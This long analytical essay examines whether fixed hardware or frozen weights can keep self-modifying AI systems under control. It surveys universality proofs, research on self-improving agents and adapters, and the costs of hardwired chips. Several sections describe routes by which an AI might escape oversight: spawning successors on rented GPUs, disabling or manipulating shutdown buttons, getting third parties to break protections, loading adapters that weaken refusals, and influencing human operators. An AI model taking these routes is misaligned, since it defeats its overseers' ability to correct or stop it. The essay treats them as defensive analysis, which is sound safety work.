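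Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed most of that outside help. They used a Lag system, which computes by repeatedly changing a string of symbols. At each step, it finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If every rule outputs the first symbol, ABC becomes BCA and then CAB. If the rule for AB outputs X instead, ABC becomes BCX. The string therefore serves as memory that the rules can edit as it rotates.

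Schuurmans and colleagues translated the universal machine into 2,027 rules, each of which looks at two symbols. They wrote a single system prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. The machine uses only these rules when it runs, so checking all 2,027 covered every possible program.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The string can grow without limit. Some rules add two symbols while the system deletes only one, and without these rules the machine could use no more space than its input takes up.
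- The model never makes a mistake. It always picks its most likely token, and the same input must give the same output each time, since one wrong symbol could ruin the rest of the run. Some other universality proofs assume that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, can calculate with unlimited precision. The Gemini result doesn't need that, as long as all 2,027 answers are right.
- Something outside the model runs the loop. It has to show the model the next two symbols and put the answer at the far end of the string, which an ordinary chat service doesn't do.

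*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves more generally that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The proof does not show that any commercial model is such a transformer. Gemini's result would carry over to a hardwired chip only if the model on the chip followed the rules as reliably as Gemini did, and a heavily compressed 8-billion-weight model might not.

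The method is also extremely slow. Moving the simulated head one cell to the right takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the string's length. For 1,000 cells, a single move would take on the order of a billion steps, or about 16 hours at one token per step and the HC1's claimed 17,000 tokens a second. But the sceptics' case doesn't depend on this method being practical, because a model with access to a programming tool can write an ordinary program and run it on an ordinary processor. Even without tools, new text in the prompt can change what a frozen model does, though experiments are needed to measure by how much.

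### Successors on other hardware

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount his design in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. The machine has a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller, and a description of itself. The controller has the description copied, gives one copy to the constructor, and attaches the other to the finished machine. The parent stays the same, but if an error or a deliberate edit alters the description, the child and its descendants will differ from the parent. A machine whose parts are completely fixed can therefore start a line of machines that change.

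An AI system could do the same by training a new model on rented GPUs. It could also open an account with another company and instruct an existing model by sending it its own goals, notes and tools. That would need only a network connection and some money.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why successors make a shutdown button hard to design. The AI system must leave its own button alone and install one in every system it builds. Suppose designers give it one score for following instructions, another for shutting down cleanly, and a button that switches between them. If the system cares only about the first score, it has no reason to give its successors a button. The designers could instead combine the scores, so that the first counts until someone presses the button and the second afterwards. The system would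 then want its successors to have the button too, but it would also have a reason to get the button pressed whenever shutting down would score better, for example by frightening the user.

The successor argument depends on what the system can reach. Von Neumann assumed a practically unlimited supply of parts floating around the machine. For an AI system, the parts are other processors, power and a way to send files. A system on an isolated server has few of these, while one with open internet access and a budget has plenty.

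### Why a system would try to get round a barrier

Omohundro (2008) considered whether people could prevent self-improvement by locking up a system's hardware and hiding its machine code, but thought that for an intelligent system, "impediments like these just become problems to solve". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave the previous year, uses the example of a robot that wants only to win at chess. The robot has a strong reason to improve its own program, because a more efficient way of choosing moves would help it win every later game. If it could not change its source code, it might build a proxy to do the improved calculation. It might also add an interpreted layer on top of the fixed code and change only that layer, using the universal machine's method to escape a restriction. Omohundro concluded that trying to block self-improvement was hopeless and that designers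 should work on the system's goals instead.

*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) is more favourable to fixed parts, at least for weaker systems. It discusses Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that could revise its own rules. Overnight, Eurisko sometimes came to rate making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then shut itself off, since a program that does nothing makes no errors. One of its rules also gave itself part of the credit for other rules' successes, which earned it a very high rating. Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, solved these problems by putting the code that judged success where the program could not modify it.

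Yampolskiy expects hiding or hardwiring the reward function, the part that scores a system's success, to work for early systems. He gives three reasons it would probably backfire with a superintelligent one: the restriction might make the system less capable than unrestricted rivals, the system would probably break the protection or get a third party to do it, and it might try to influence its designers if it realised they had limited its access. These are predictions, whereas in Eurisko a protected part actually worked, although only against a very simple program.

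A system's goal gives it a reason to attack some fixed parts but not others. Omohundro expected the chess robot to protect its goal. Increasing its counter of games won would not win any more games, so the change would be bad by the robot's present standards. The robot would have little reason to break into a memory chip that held this goal, because the chip would help preserve it. It would have a reason to disable a shutdown switch, since it can't win games while switched off. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* makes the same point about code. If a system can edit its source and finds a section that would replace its goal, it has a reason to delete that section. The incentive argument therefore applies most strongly to switches and limits, which are the parts that designers most want to keep fixed.

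A system may not always protect its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that a system might change its goal to bargain or make threats more effectively, if others could partly observe that goal. Yampolskiy also doubts that a system can reliably predict the effects of changing itself. He argues that if it were right 99% of the time and made trillions of decisions a second, it would go wrong as soon as somebody turned it on. But this argument treats every decision as a decision to self-modify, and a careful system could refuse any change whose effects it could not predict.

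Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Even if he was right about motives, wanting to get past a barrier doesn't give a system the means to do it, such as a way to restore a burnt fuse. The motive does make the system search harder for design flaws and for people who might help, so designers should assume that someone will eventually try any weakness they leave.

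### A theorem about programs that rewrite themselves

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about rules that a program stores inside itself. They consider a program whose source code e consists of a working part, the body H, and a description φ(H) from which it can reconstruct H:

e = φ(H) ‖ H,

where ‖ joins two pieces of text. The body contains three things:

- The kernel is the code that simulates the program, copies it and controls each round.
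- The settings specify a modification rule M, an evaluator V, a time limit T, and the place in the code where the program starts.
- The payload is any other data.

In each round, the program reads its own source, simulates itself for at most T steps, judges the result and writes its next version:

e′ = M(V(f_T(e))).

Here f_T(e) is the record of the simulated run together with the source. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that a program can work on its own source in this way. Zhang and colleagues call a sequence of versions viable if every version, except possibly the last, still does this.

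Their theorem is that some finite, viable sequence leads from any such program to any source code, and that every region of the body can be rewritten. The proof starts with an evaluator that accepts everything and a modification rule that replaces the payload with the next string in a list of all possible strings, shortest first. After finitely many rounds, the payload is the target source code. One last modification rule then makes that code the next version.

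Rewriting the kernel needs more care, because the kernel does the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues use three steps:

1. The program stores the new kernel in its payload as data.
2. It changes its starting point, so that the next version runs the new kernel.
3. The new kernel overwrites the old one.

Suppose the source contains the safety rule "never open a network connection". By the theorem, some viable sequence rewrites it. The evaluator could reject every such change, but its code is in the source too, and another sequence rewrites the evaluator first. Zhang and colleagues title the resulting corollary "No internal hard invariants". A rule that has to survive unconditionally must be enforced by something outside the program to which the program has no write access, such as hardware, a separate runtime or an institution.

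The proof establishes less than this because it relies on a convenient choice of M and V instead of the ones the program starts with. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, each version's stored M and V determine the next version, so a given program has only one possible sequence of versions. A program whose M always returns the source unchanged, for example, reproduces itself forever and never reaches any other source code, so its safety rule survives without any outside boundary. In a remark on the proof, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter evaluator restricts the changes a system actually makes.

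The proof supports the weaker conclusion that a region's place in the source does not protect it. Whether the region survives therefore depends on how the program decides what to change, and that decision procedure is also in the source. This matters for AI systems because nobody can read a large model's weights and confirm that the model will never make a particular edit.

Checking each change in advance has limits too. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that, for systems with unrestricted self-modification, no algorithm can always determine whether a safety property that holds now will hold after the next change. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Some self-modifying programs are still easy to certify, such as one that always returns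 itself.

### Why both sides can cite the theorem

Supporters of fixed hardware can argue that protecting stored bits is useful even if it leaves behaviour open. A safety rule in mask ROM stays intact whatever the system decides, unlike one in a file the system can edit. A fixed evaluator also provides a stable standard for judging changes. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) makes the related argument that any guarantee about self-modification is relative to some context that stays stable during the judgement.

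Sceptics can reply that the boundary guarantees only that the protected region stays the same. Suppose an engineer stores the rule "never open a network connection" in mask ROM, and the first version of the program reads it before each action. If a later version skips that step, the rule remains unchanged in the chip but no longer affects what the program does. To enforce the rule, the fixed part has to control the network connection itself.

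A hash comparison easily shows whether stored bits have changed, but Rice's theorem rules out any equally general check on what the program around those bits will do. The theorem is therefore a reason to use hardware rather than software rules to keep a rule intact, but the designer still has to make the rule effective.

Zhang and colleagues want people to be able to veto changes, and they want the equipment that enforces the veto to be physically and administratively outside the system's reach. They describe human and institutional oversight as currently the only natural boundary. Their corollary also allows hardware or a separate runtime to be the boundary, so it doesn't require human oversight.

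### What the defenders reply

Defenders of fixed hardware point out that no real machine has unlimited memory. A frozen model with a limited context and no outside memory is only a finite automaton, as Schuurmans showed. But the number of states is too large for this to make testing practical. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for 4,000 of them, there are

100,000^4,000 = 10^20,000

possible inputs. Finite memory is more useful as a limit on size. A system with one megabyte of writable memory cannot store a four-gigabyte successor there.

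Defenders also object that universality doesn't mean someone can steer a given model into any behaviour. Gemini followed 2,027 rules for rewriting symbols, and a model could do this perfectly and still refuse to describe how to make a poison. An attacker could have the model simulate a program that prints the recipe, but the attacker would have to supply that program, recipe included, and the model would only run it, very slowly. This objection is convincing against the mathematical results but weaker against ordinary prompts, which can draw on what the model already knows.

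The defenders' case is strongest when the fixed part sits on the system's only path to the outside world, like the reference monitor, instead of trying to fix what the system computes. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits the software around its model under restrictions of this kind. The agent's code runs in fresh containers with the network off by default. A kernel outside the agent's reach grades its work in a separate container and rejects any edit that changes a kernel-owned file by even one byte. Agents cannot publish anything, so the human operator carried out every external step. The agent can therefore rewrite a great deal without gaining a new way out. These barriers are software, though, and a flaw in the container system could let the agent through. Fixed hardware on the same path would leave the agent less to attack.

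*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a similar separation, in which an agent that creates a new capability doesn't automatically get permission to use it. It also recommends physical or spending limits on consequential actions, because restoring an earlier version of the software cannot undo everything the software has done. Suppose a server's only connection to a bank passes through a circuit that allows at most ten payments a day, each of up to $100. The AI system can then lose no more than $1,000 a day, however it rewrites itself, and we can know this without analysing its code.

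Limiting each action doesn't always make a series of actions safe. If a circuit allows only four commands to a chemical plant, engineers can test all four, but not all 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible sequences of 30 commands. A sequence may be dangerous because of its order, such as heating a tank before opening its valve. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* lists checking combined behaviour as an open problem.

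The agent can also affect the outside world through a human operator who acts on its results, and no circuit on the network cable would stop it from influencing that person's decisions.

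## How much a system can change while its weights stay fixed

In principle, a frozen model can run any program it receives as text. To measure how much real models improve when they can write their own notes, adapters or code, researchers have tested the same model before and after it adapts. The success rate more than triples in some experiments and does not change in others, mostly because the experiments differ in what the system can still modify and what the task requires.

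### Notes and examples

If the prompt and stored memory are the only writable parts, an agent can still learn by keeping records. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes the usual cycle. Before a task, the agent looks up a relevant skill in its memory. It carries out the task with that skill in its prompt, then revises the memory based on the result.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on customer service for a simulated bank. In each of 97 tasks, the agent talked to a simulated customer and had to leave the bank's database in the right state. It wasn't given the bank's rules, so it had to search for them in about 700 policy documents. Each agent tried every task four times. After each conversation, it wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a store that it could search later. In one version of the experiment, the agent was told only whether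 it had succeeded, and in another it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

Without a memory, Mistral Large failed 84 of the 97 tasks on all four attempts, so its success rate was between 3% and 13%. Learning only from success or failure multiplied that rate by 1.6, and learning from corrections multiplied it by 2.6. With corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had always failed at least once. Learning from corrections also raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

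Part of this is recall, because the later attempts were at the same tasks and an agent that had received the correct actions could look them up. The version without corrections is better evidence of learning, because its agent saw only answers it had found itself. All three authors work for the company that makes the memory system.

Tablan and colleagues then let each model read the store that the other had built from corrections. Sonnet's notes raised Mistral's success rate by 22.4 points, to at least 25.7%, slightly above Sonnet's own rate without notes. Mistral's notes raised Sonnet's rate by 6.6 points. An operator could therefore copy a text file to give an old model built into a chip some of what a newer model has learned about a particular job. An AI system with access to the notes could do the same.

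Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, ruled out simple recall by scoring the agent on each task before it could learn anything from that task. Their agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four settings:

- fixing bugs in one Python library;
- managing files through simulated apps;
- taking measurements in a text-based laboratory;
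- repairing faulty database queries.

It made 16 attempts at a time, and the whole experiment was repeated with five different task orders. The most successful memory policy added one successful attempt per task to the prompt until the space ran out. This raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. The gain was largest in the laboratory, from 15.6% to 53.2%, and smallest for the database queries, from 28.5% to 32.7%.

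The examples saved the agent from searching again for things it had already found, such as how an app's commands work, but they also taught it to skip checks that each new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without running a single query first. Neither a safety test at the start of the deployment nor any check on the weights would have caught this change.

Written advice can be much less useful than this. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives results for four models on tasks from six job roles. Skills written by a language model raised the average score by only 0.9 to 2.5 points. With skills written by people, GPT 5.4 Mini dropped from 44.0% to 39.5% and Nemotron 3 120B from 31.9% to 28.1%. Perhaps a capable model already knows most of what general advice contains and learns much more from a record of the exact environment.

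Notes can also deteriorate. Agents often summarise old material to save space, and Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which summarising lost 60% of the stored facts and silently dropped constraints on behaviour. A safety rule that exists only in an agent's notes could therefore disappear without an attack.

### Adapters

An adapter changes the calculation itself. A weight matrix W turns a list of numbers x into Wx. The LoRA type of adapter adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

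Wx + B(Ax).

Suppose W has d = 4,096 rows and columns, and the adapter has rank r = 16. A condenses the 4,096 inputs into 16 numbers, and B expands those into 4,096 corrections. The adapter therefore contains

2dr = 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

new numbers, compared with d² = 16,777,216 in W, or 1 for every 128. At the same ratio, an adapter for a whole model of 8 billion weights would have about 63 million numbers and take up 125 MB at two bytes each. On an ordinary GPU, the operator can add BA to W and store the result as a new matrix. A chip with hardwired weights has to calculate the correction separately, and the HC1 has writable memory for this purpose.

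The correction can depend on only 16 combinations of the inputs, but for some kinds of training this limit hardly matters. *SRPO* (2026) describes a method in which a model reflects on its failed attempts and then learns from the reflections. With an adapter of rank 128, the model reached 97.8% of the accuracy that training all the weights gave on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. If full training scored 73.3%, the method's headline result, the difference is about half a problem. *SRPO* reports that the adapter has 1.3% of the trainable numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the formula above unless the model's matrices are much wider than 4,096. It also cites earlier work in which adapters fell 13% behind full training after large-scale training on example answers, so small adapters probably lack the capacity when there is a lot to learn.

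Whether an adapter can undo a model's trained refusals matters more for safety. Gong and colleagues note that a fine-tuned model may gain capability while refusing dangerous requests less reliably. They cite studies of harmful and harmless fine-tuning as reasons to test safety separately from capability after every update. Several defences exist, including Safe LoRA, which is designed for adapters, but Gong and colleagues say it is unclear whether protections established at one point survive a long series of different updates.

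*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an adapter can change a related behaviour. Qwen3-8B was given a set of complicated rules to follow while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, adjusting its methods as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B kept to the rules 27.2% of the time at first, and 75.2% of the time after an adapter was trained on its experience of 100 scenarios. The researchers didn't try to train the opposite behaviour, but an adapter might be able to lower obedience by a similar amount. A developer who hardwires a model to preserve its refusals therefore also needs to control who can load an adapter.

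### The code around the model

The scaffold gives an AI system more to work with, because it can contain any program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold while the underlying model stays frozen. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible for practical AI systems, so the Darwin version tries each change and tests the result. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps:

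1. A control program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The control program tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The agents run in isolated containers with time limits. They can't change the control program, the archive or the method for choosing parents, so even this system has a fixed core.

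The first agent solved 20.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the improvements were ordinary software engineering, such as adding the ability to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single piece of text, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

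Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent did all the editing, and progress soon slowed. This suggests that the agents' changes had also made them better at changing themselves. The other had no archive and always edited the latest version, so a single bad change could hold back every later version.

Picking the best of many agents exaggerates the gain, because the top score is partly luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full set. Some of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar work. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

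Zhang and colleagues also put other models into the same scaffolds, which helps to separate the contribution of the code from that of the weights:

| Model | SWE-bench score with the starting scaffold | Score with the evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), used during the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

With the starting scaffold, all three models score about the same. With better tools, the newer Claude model scores 9.5 points higher than its predecessor, while o3-mini improves on its own starting score by only 10 points. How much a system gains by rewriting its scaffold therefore depends heavily on the frozen model inside it, although o3-mini may have gained less partly because the scaffold evolved around a different model.

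Similar systems have reached higher scores. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA, a self-improving coding agent developed at about the same time, went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks in 15 rounds, and wrote itself a better editor and tools for navigating code. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% on 60 tasks for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for a more recent system that uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

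These scores can't show whether the newer loops are better, because the underlying models differ. The samples are also small. On 60 tasks, a score of 56.7% means 34 solved, only four more than a score of 50%. Zhang and colleagues add that SWE-bench tasks probably appear in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores.

It is also unclear whether the gains level off. They leveled off quickly in the control where the editing agent stayed the same. The full system was still improving on its earlier agents late in a run of about two weeks, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep helping. They say the frozen model inherently limits their system, and they would like a future version to rewrite its own training code. They also suggest giving such a system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

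### Fewer steps on the same chip

An agent that can edit its scaffold might also be able to edit its inference code. Chen's timings suggested that better code could make an H100 three to five times as fast for a single user, after which memory speed prevents any further gain. That limit applies to the number of passes the chip can make per second, so the agent could still finish a task sooner by using fewer passes.

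Stored experience can considerably reduce the number of turns an agent needs. In one laboratory task from Mirtaheri and colleagues, the agent had to measure the temperature of a substance and put it in the right box. Without notes, it ran out of turns after 30. With a trained adapter it took 19 turns, and with earlier examples in the prompt it took 12. Frozen weights and a fixed chip didn't prevent this kind of speed-up, because the agent no longer had to search for things whose locations were in its stored experience.

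The notes slow generation, since the chip has to read their KV cache at every step. In the earlier H100 example, 128,000 tokens of text lowered the speed ceiling by about two thirds, so notes of that length would save time only if they cut the number of generated tokens by more than that. Shorter notes would save time with a much smaller cut.

### Frozen weights compared with retraining

A system with frozen weights could still improve by changing its notes and code, but freezing would be a strong restriction if updating the weights achieved far more. Experiments that try both on the same tasks have given conflicting results.

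Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained adapters on the same stream of tasks using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in its better attempts. Training alone raised the success rate to 37.0%, compared with 49.4% for examples in the prompt. Doing both gave 51.6%, which is too close to 49.4% to be sure of a difference. With a less effective memory policy, adding training raised the rate more clearly, from 43.5% to 49.8%, and it helped in all 20 combinations of setting and task order. It also restored some of the checks that the examples had taught the agent to skip.

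*GEPA* (2025) likewise found that rewriting prompts could beat reinforcement learning. A model examines failed attempts in words and proposes a better prompt. Across six tasks, this method outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. This is probably because a written diagnosis can identify the mistake, while reinforcement learning gets only a score from each attempt.

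Fallah and colleagues found the opposite when they tested rule-following under attack. With examples from earlier conversations in the prompt, the model kept to its rules 24.1% of the time, slightly less than the 27.2% it managed without them. Training an adapter raised the rate to between 43.9% and 75.2%, depending on the method. The most successful method trained the model to answer as it would have if it had been shown feedback. When Mirtaheri and colleagues tried the same method, it lowered the average from 28.8% to 27.1%. Results evidently depend heavily on the training method, so one poor result is weak evidence of what a better method would achieve.

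*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared training with changes to the scaffold. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, a better scaffold matched the best result from training while using about 6% as many attempts by the model, not counting the work done by the program that wrote the scaffolds. Much of the gain came from retrieving more useful documents, a step the scaffold controls.

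On competition mathematics, the same approach failed almost completely. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, usually kept writing until it reached the length limit. Changes to the scaffold, such as limits on the length of each response and a final prompt to give an answer, brought its accuracy to 0.42%, or about 2 correct attempts out of 480. Training brought it to 15.42%, or 74 out of 480, mainly because the model learned to finish in time. Alternating between training and scaffold changes reached 24.79%, and a different schedule reached 28.33%. After a little training, scaffold changes that had been nearly useless began to help. This is the clearest case here of frozen weights limiting a system, although a larger model would probably not have had this problem.

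Both methods also work for learning a person's preferences. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), people each worked with an agent on 20 writing or design tasks and corrected its drafts. Agents that kept notes improved by 4.5% to 12.9%, and agents that trained an adapter by 4.5% to 20.9%. On new tasks for the same people, the improvement was 3.2% to 6.6% with notes and 4.8% to 5.2% with an adapter. Only five people tested each method in each field, and different people tested different methods, so these figures don't show which method is better.

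| Task | Before | Weights frozen | Adapter or weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks in four settings (Mirtaheri and colleagues) | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% |
| Keeping to rules under attack (Fallah and colleagues) | 27.2% | 24.1% | 75.2% |
| Competition mathematics (Kim and colleagues) | Close to zero | 0.42% | 15.42% |
| Search questions (Kim and colleagues) | Not comparable | About equal to training | About equal to the scaffold |
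| Writing and design (Wang and colleagues) | Varies | 4.5% to 12.9% better | 4.5% to 20.9% better |

One explanation fits most of these results. Notes and code do well when the model lacks information about its surroundings, such as how a library is organised or which documents to fetch, while training does well when the model has the information but lacks a habit, such as stopping in time or resisting a persuasive user. However, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods of each kind and found that reinforcement learning adapted best when facts had changed, where notes might seem to have the advantage, although it was sensitive to errors in the reward.

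Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, give a theoretical reason why notes might fall behind. Suppose a company uses 100 kinds of contract clause and has its own convention for combining any two of them. There are 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. An agent with notes gets every stored pair right. For the others it has to generalise from examples, and succeeds a fraction a of the time. If it has stored a share s of the pairs, its overall accuracy is

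s + (1 − s)a.

With a = 0.5, reaching 90% accuracy requires s = 0.8, or 3,960 stored examples. If a model instead learns the company's underlying rule in its weights, the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the rule is and may be far smaller than the number of pairs.

The result depends on *a* staying low. If the frozen model can work out the rule from a few examples, or somebody writes the rule into its notes, *a* approaches 1 and the disadvantage disappears. Xu and colleagues accept this and note that developers can measure *a* for their own tasks. They also count an adapter as learned state, so their argument applies to a chip with hardwired weights only if the chip has no adapters.

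In the comparisons above, Mirtaheri, Fallah, Wang and their respective colleagues all trained adapters and left the main weights unchanged, so a hardwired chip that accepts adapters could in principle use either kind of learning. It could not replace its main weights, as a developer does by training a new model on trillions of tokens. None of these experiments tested a change on that scale. The closest is in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where rewriting the scaffold added 30 points to the best agent's score and switching the model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet then added 9.5. That result covers one model generation on one benchmark, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their case for learning in the weights has yet to be tested on a frontier model with equal computing power for both sides.

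## What fixing costs in speed, money and updating

A developer who has trained a better model can put it on a GPU server by replacing a file. The owner of a hardwired chip has to order new chips, which costs far more and takes months. But the hardwired chip is much faster. Taalas reports that its HC1 generates text about 74 times as fast as an H200 GPU.

By contrast, secure boot, attestation and trusted execution environments slow the machine down by giving it extra work, but they leave the model replaceable.

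### What checks and isolation cost in speed

In its confidential-computing mode, an H100 calculates at close to its normal speed on data in its own memory. Most of the delay comes from encrypting everything that passes between the GPU and the main processor. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* that the mode reduced speed by less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model, and that the reduction was close to zero with large models and long texts. Large models slow down less because they spend longer calculating each token, but each token is still only a few bytes to transfer. NVIDIA claims that its newer Blackwell GPUs run at nearly the same speed with the mode on or off.

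Chen's timings imply that Llama 3.1 8B runs at 62 tokens a second on an H100, so a 7% loss is about four tokens a second. Rechecking the weights every 30 seconds would take roughly another 2% of the GPU's time. Together, these checks would reduce speed by less than Chen gained for one model by launching its GPU programs more efficiently. An operator who often switches models would notice a longer delay, since all the weights have to cross the encrypted connection each time.

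Isolation can slow a system much more if a checker intervenes in every small operation, as in the security-kernel operating systems that Rushby and Randell described. A language model is better suited to isolation because it does a lot of calculation between exchanges with the outside world.

### What new weights cost to manufacture

Photomasks are most of the cost of updating a hardwired chip. Liu and colleagues estimate that a full set for one chip costs about $30 million in a 5-nanometre process. Building a separate multiplier for every weight of GPT-oss 120B would take more than 200 different chips, and more than $6 billion in masks. Storing the weights in the wiring reduces the number of chips to 16, but separate mask sets for them would still cost $480 million.

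Each set has 70 masks, and 60 of them are the same for all 16 chips because only the upper wiring depends on the weights. The whole system therefore needs

60 + (16 × 10) = 220 masks

instead of 1,120. When the developer changes only the weights, the factory reuses the 60 shared masks and makes 160 new ones for the upper wiring. Engineers call this kind of partial remake a respin.

The reusable masks are also the most expensive. A factory prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which can't pass through an ordinary transparent mask, so the mask has to reflect it. That makes the mask five to eight times as expensive. Liu and colleagues put the weights in wires coarse enough to print with an older type of ultraviolet light. By their totals, the reusable masks average about $460,000 each, and the masks that carry weights about $230,000.

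| Cost | First version | Weights-only respin |
|---|---|---|
| Photomasks | $64.6 million | $36.9 million |
| Everything else | $119.4 million, including design tools, licences and services | $7.4 million, for wafers, testing and packaging |
| Total | $184 million | $44.3 million |

These are estimates for a chip that nobody has made. The lower price also applies only to new weights for the same architecture. Liu and colleagues leave other changes, such as different layer sizes, to future work, so a successor to GPT-oss with wider layers would probably need another first version. They estimate that a first version would cost $38 million for Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, and $462 million for Kimi K2, with a trillion. Taalas's experience makes the $38 million figure plausible. Bajic, one of the company's founders, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that it spent a total of $30 million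 on its first product, a Llama of the same size, though that chip, the HC1, uses an older and cheaper process.

Liu and colleagues argue that their design saves money even with yearly updates. Over three years, they put eight of their systems at $274.8 million, including two respins, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s at $530.4 million. The eight systems would also produce 4.44 times as many tokens, so each dollar would buy 8.57 times as many. But this calculation uses the doubtful figure of 45 tokens a second for an H100. The advantage disappears if an H100 reaches

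45 × 8.57 ≈ 386 tokens a second.

Scaling Chen's measurements to this model gave 280 to 460 tokens a second for a single user, and batching would raise a GPU's total output further. Eight systems would therefore probably not earn back the cost of yearly respins. A larger fleet might, because the masks cost the same whether the factory makes eight systems or eight hundred.

### Two months from model to chip

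According to Bajic, Taalas can turn a model it has never seen before into hardware in two months. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* attributes this speed to changing only two metal layers from one model to the next. The factory could prepare the rest of the chip in advance. Liu and colleagues similarly propose stocking part-finished wafers that lack only the upper wiring.

The German hardware site Hardwareluxx says that sending a design to the factory and verifying the result normally takes several months, and it expects a much faster turnaround to cost extra. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, also presumes a long lead time. The model in the HC1 dates from July 2024, and Taalas announced the chip 19 months later, in February 2026. However, Taalas was designing the whole chip in that time, not just changing two layers. A better test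 of the claim would be the time from the release of a second model to a working chip on the same platform.

Even a two-month turnaround may be too slow for a company that wants to sell the best model available. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the median leading model has held the top spot for about seven weeks. If a manufacturer began work on the day a typical leader came out, another model would overtake that leader before the chips were ready.

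Seven weeks is also a short time over which to recover the cost of a respin:

$44.3 million ÷ 365 days ≈ $0.12 million a day

$44.3 million ÷ 49 days ≈ $0.90 million a day.

Eight systems running at full speed would produce about 173 billion tokens a day. The respin would then add about $0.70 to the price of a million tokens if the version lasted a year, and about $5.20 if it lasted seven weeks. The systems would never run at full speed all day, so the real added cost per token would be higher.

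But a model can stay useful long after better ones appear. A company that uses one to sort customer complaints, for example, only needs it to keep sorting them correctly. Wright and colleagues suggest replacing fixed models about once a year, roughly as often as the main commercial model families have had major new versions. Liu and colleagues assume that a model stays in production for three years. If the weights went unchanged for that long, a $44.3 million respin would cost about $40,000 a day. Hardwiring therefore suits steady jobs much better than competition at the frontier.

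Manufacturing a chip also fixes the engineering decisions behind it. Bajic explains that when Taalas began the HC1, the industry had no standard for very low-precision numbers, so the company used its own 3-bit format. It now prefers a standard 4-bit format but can't change the chips it has already made.

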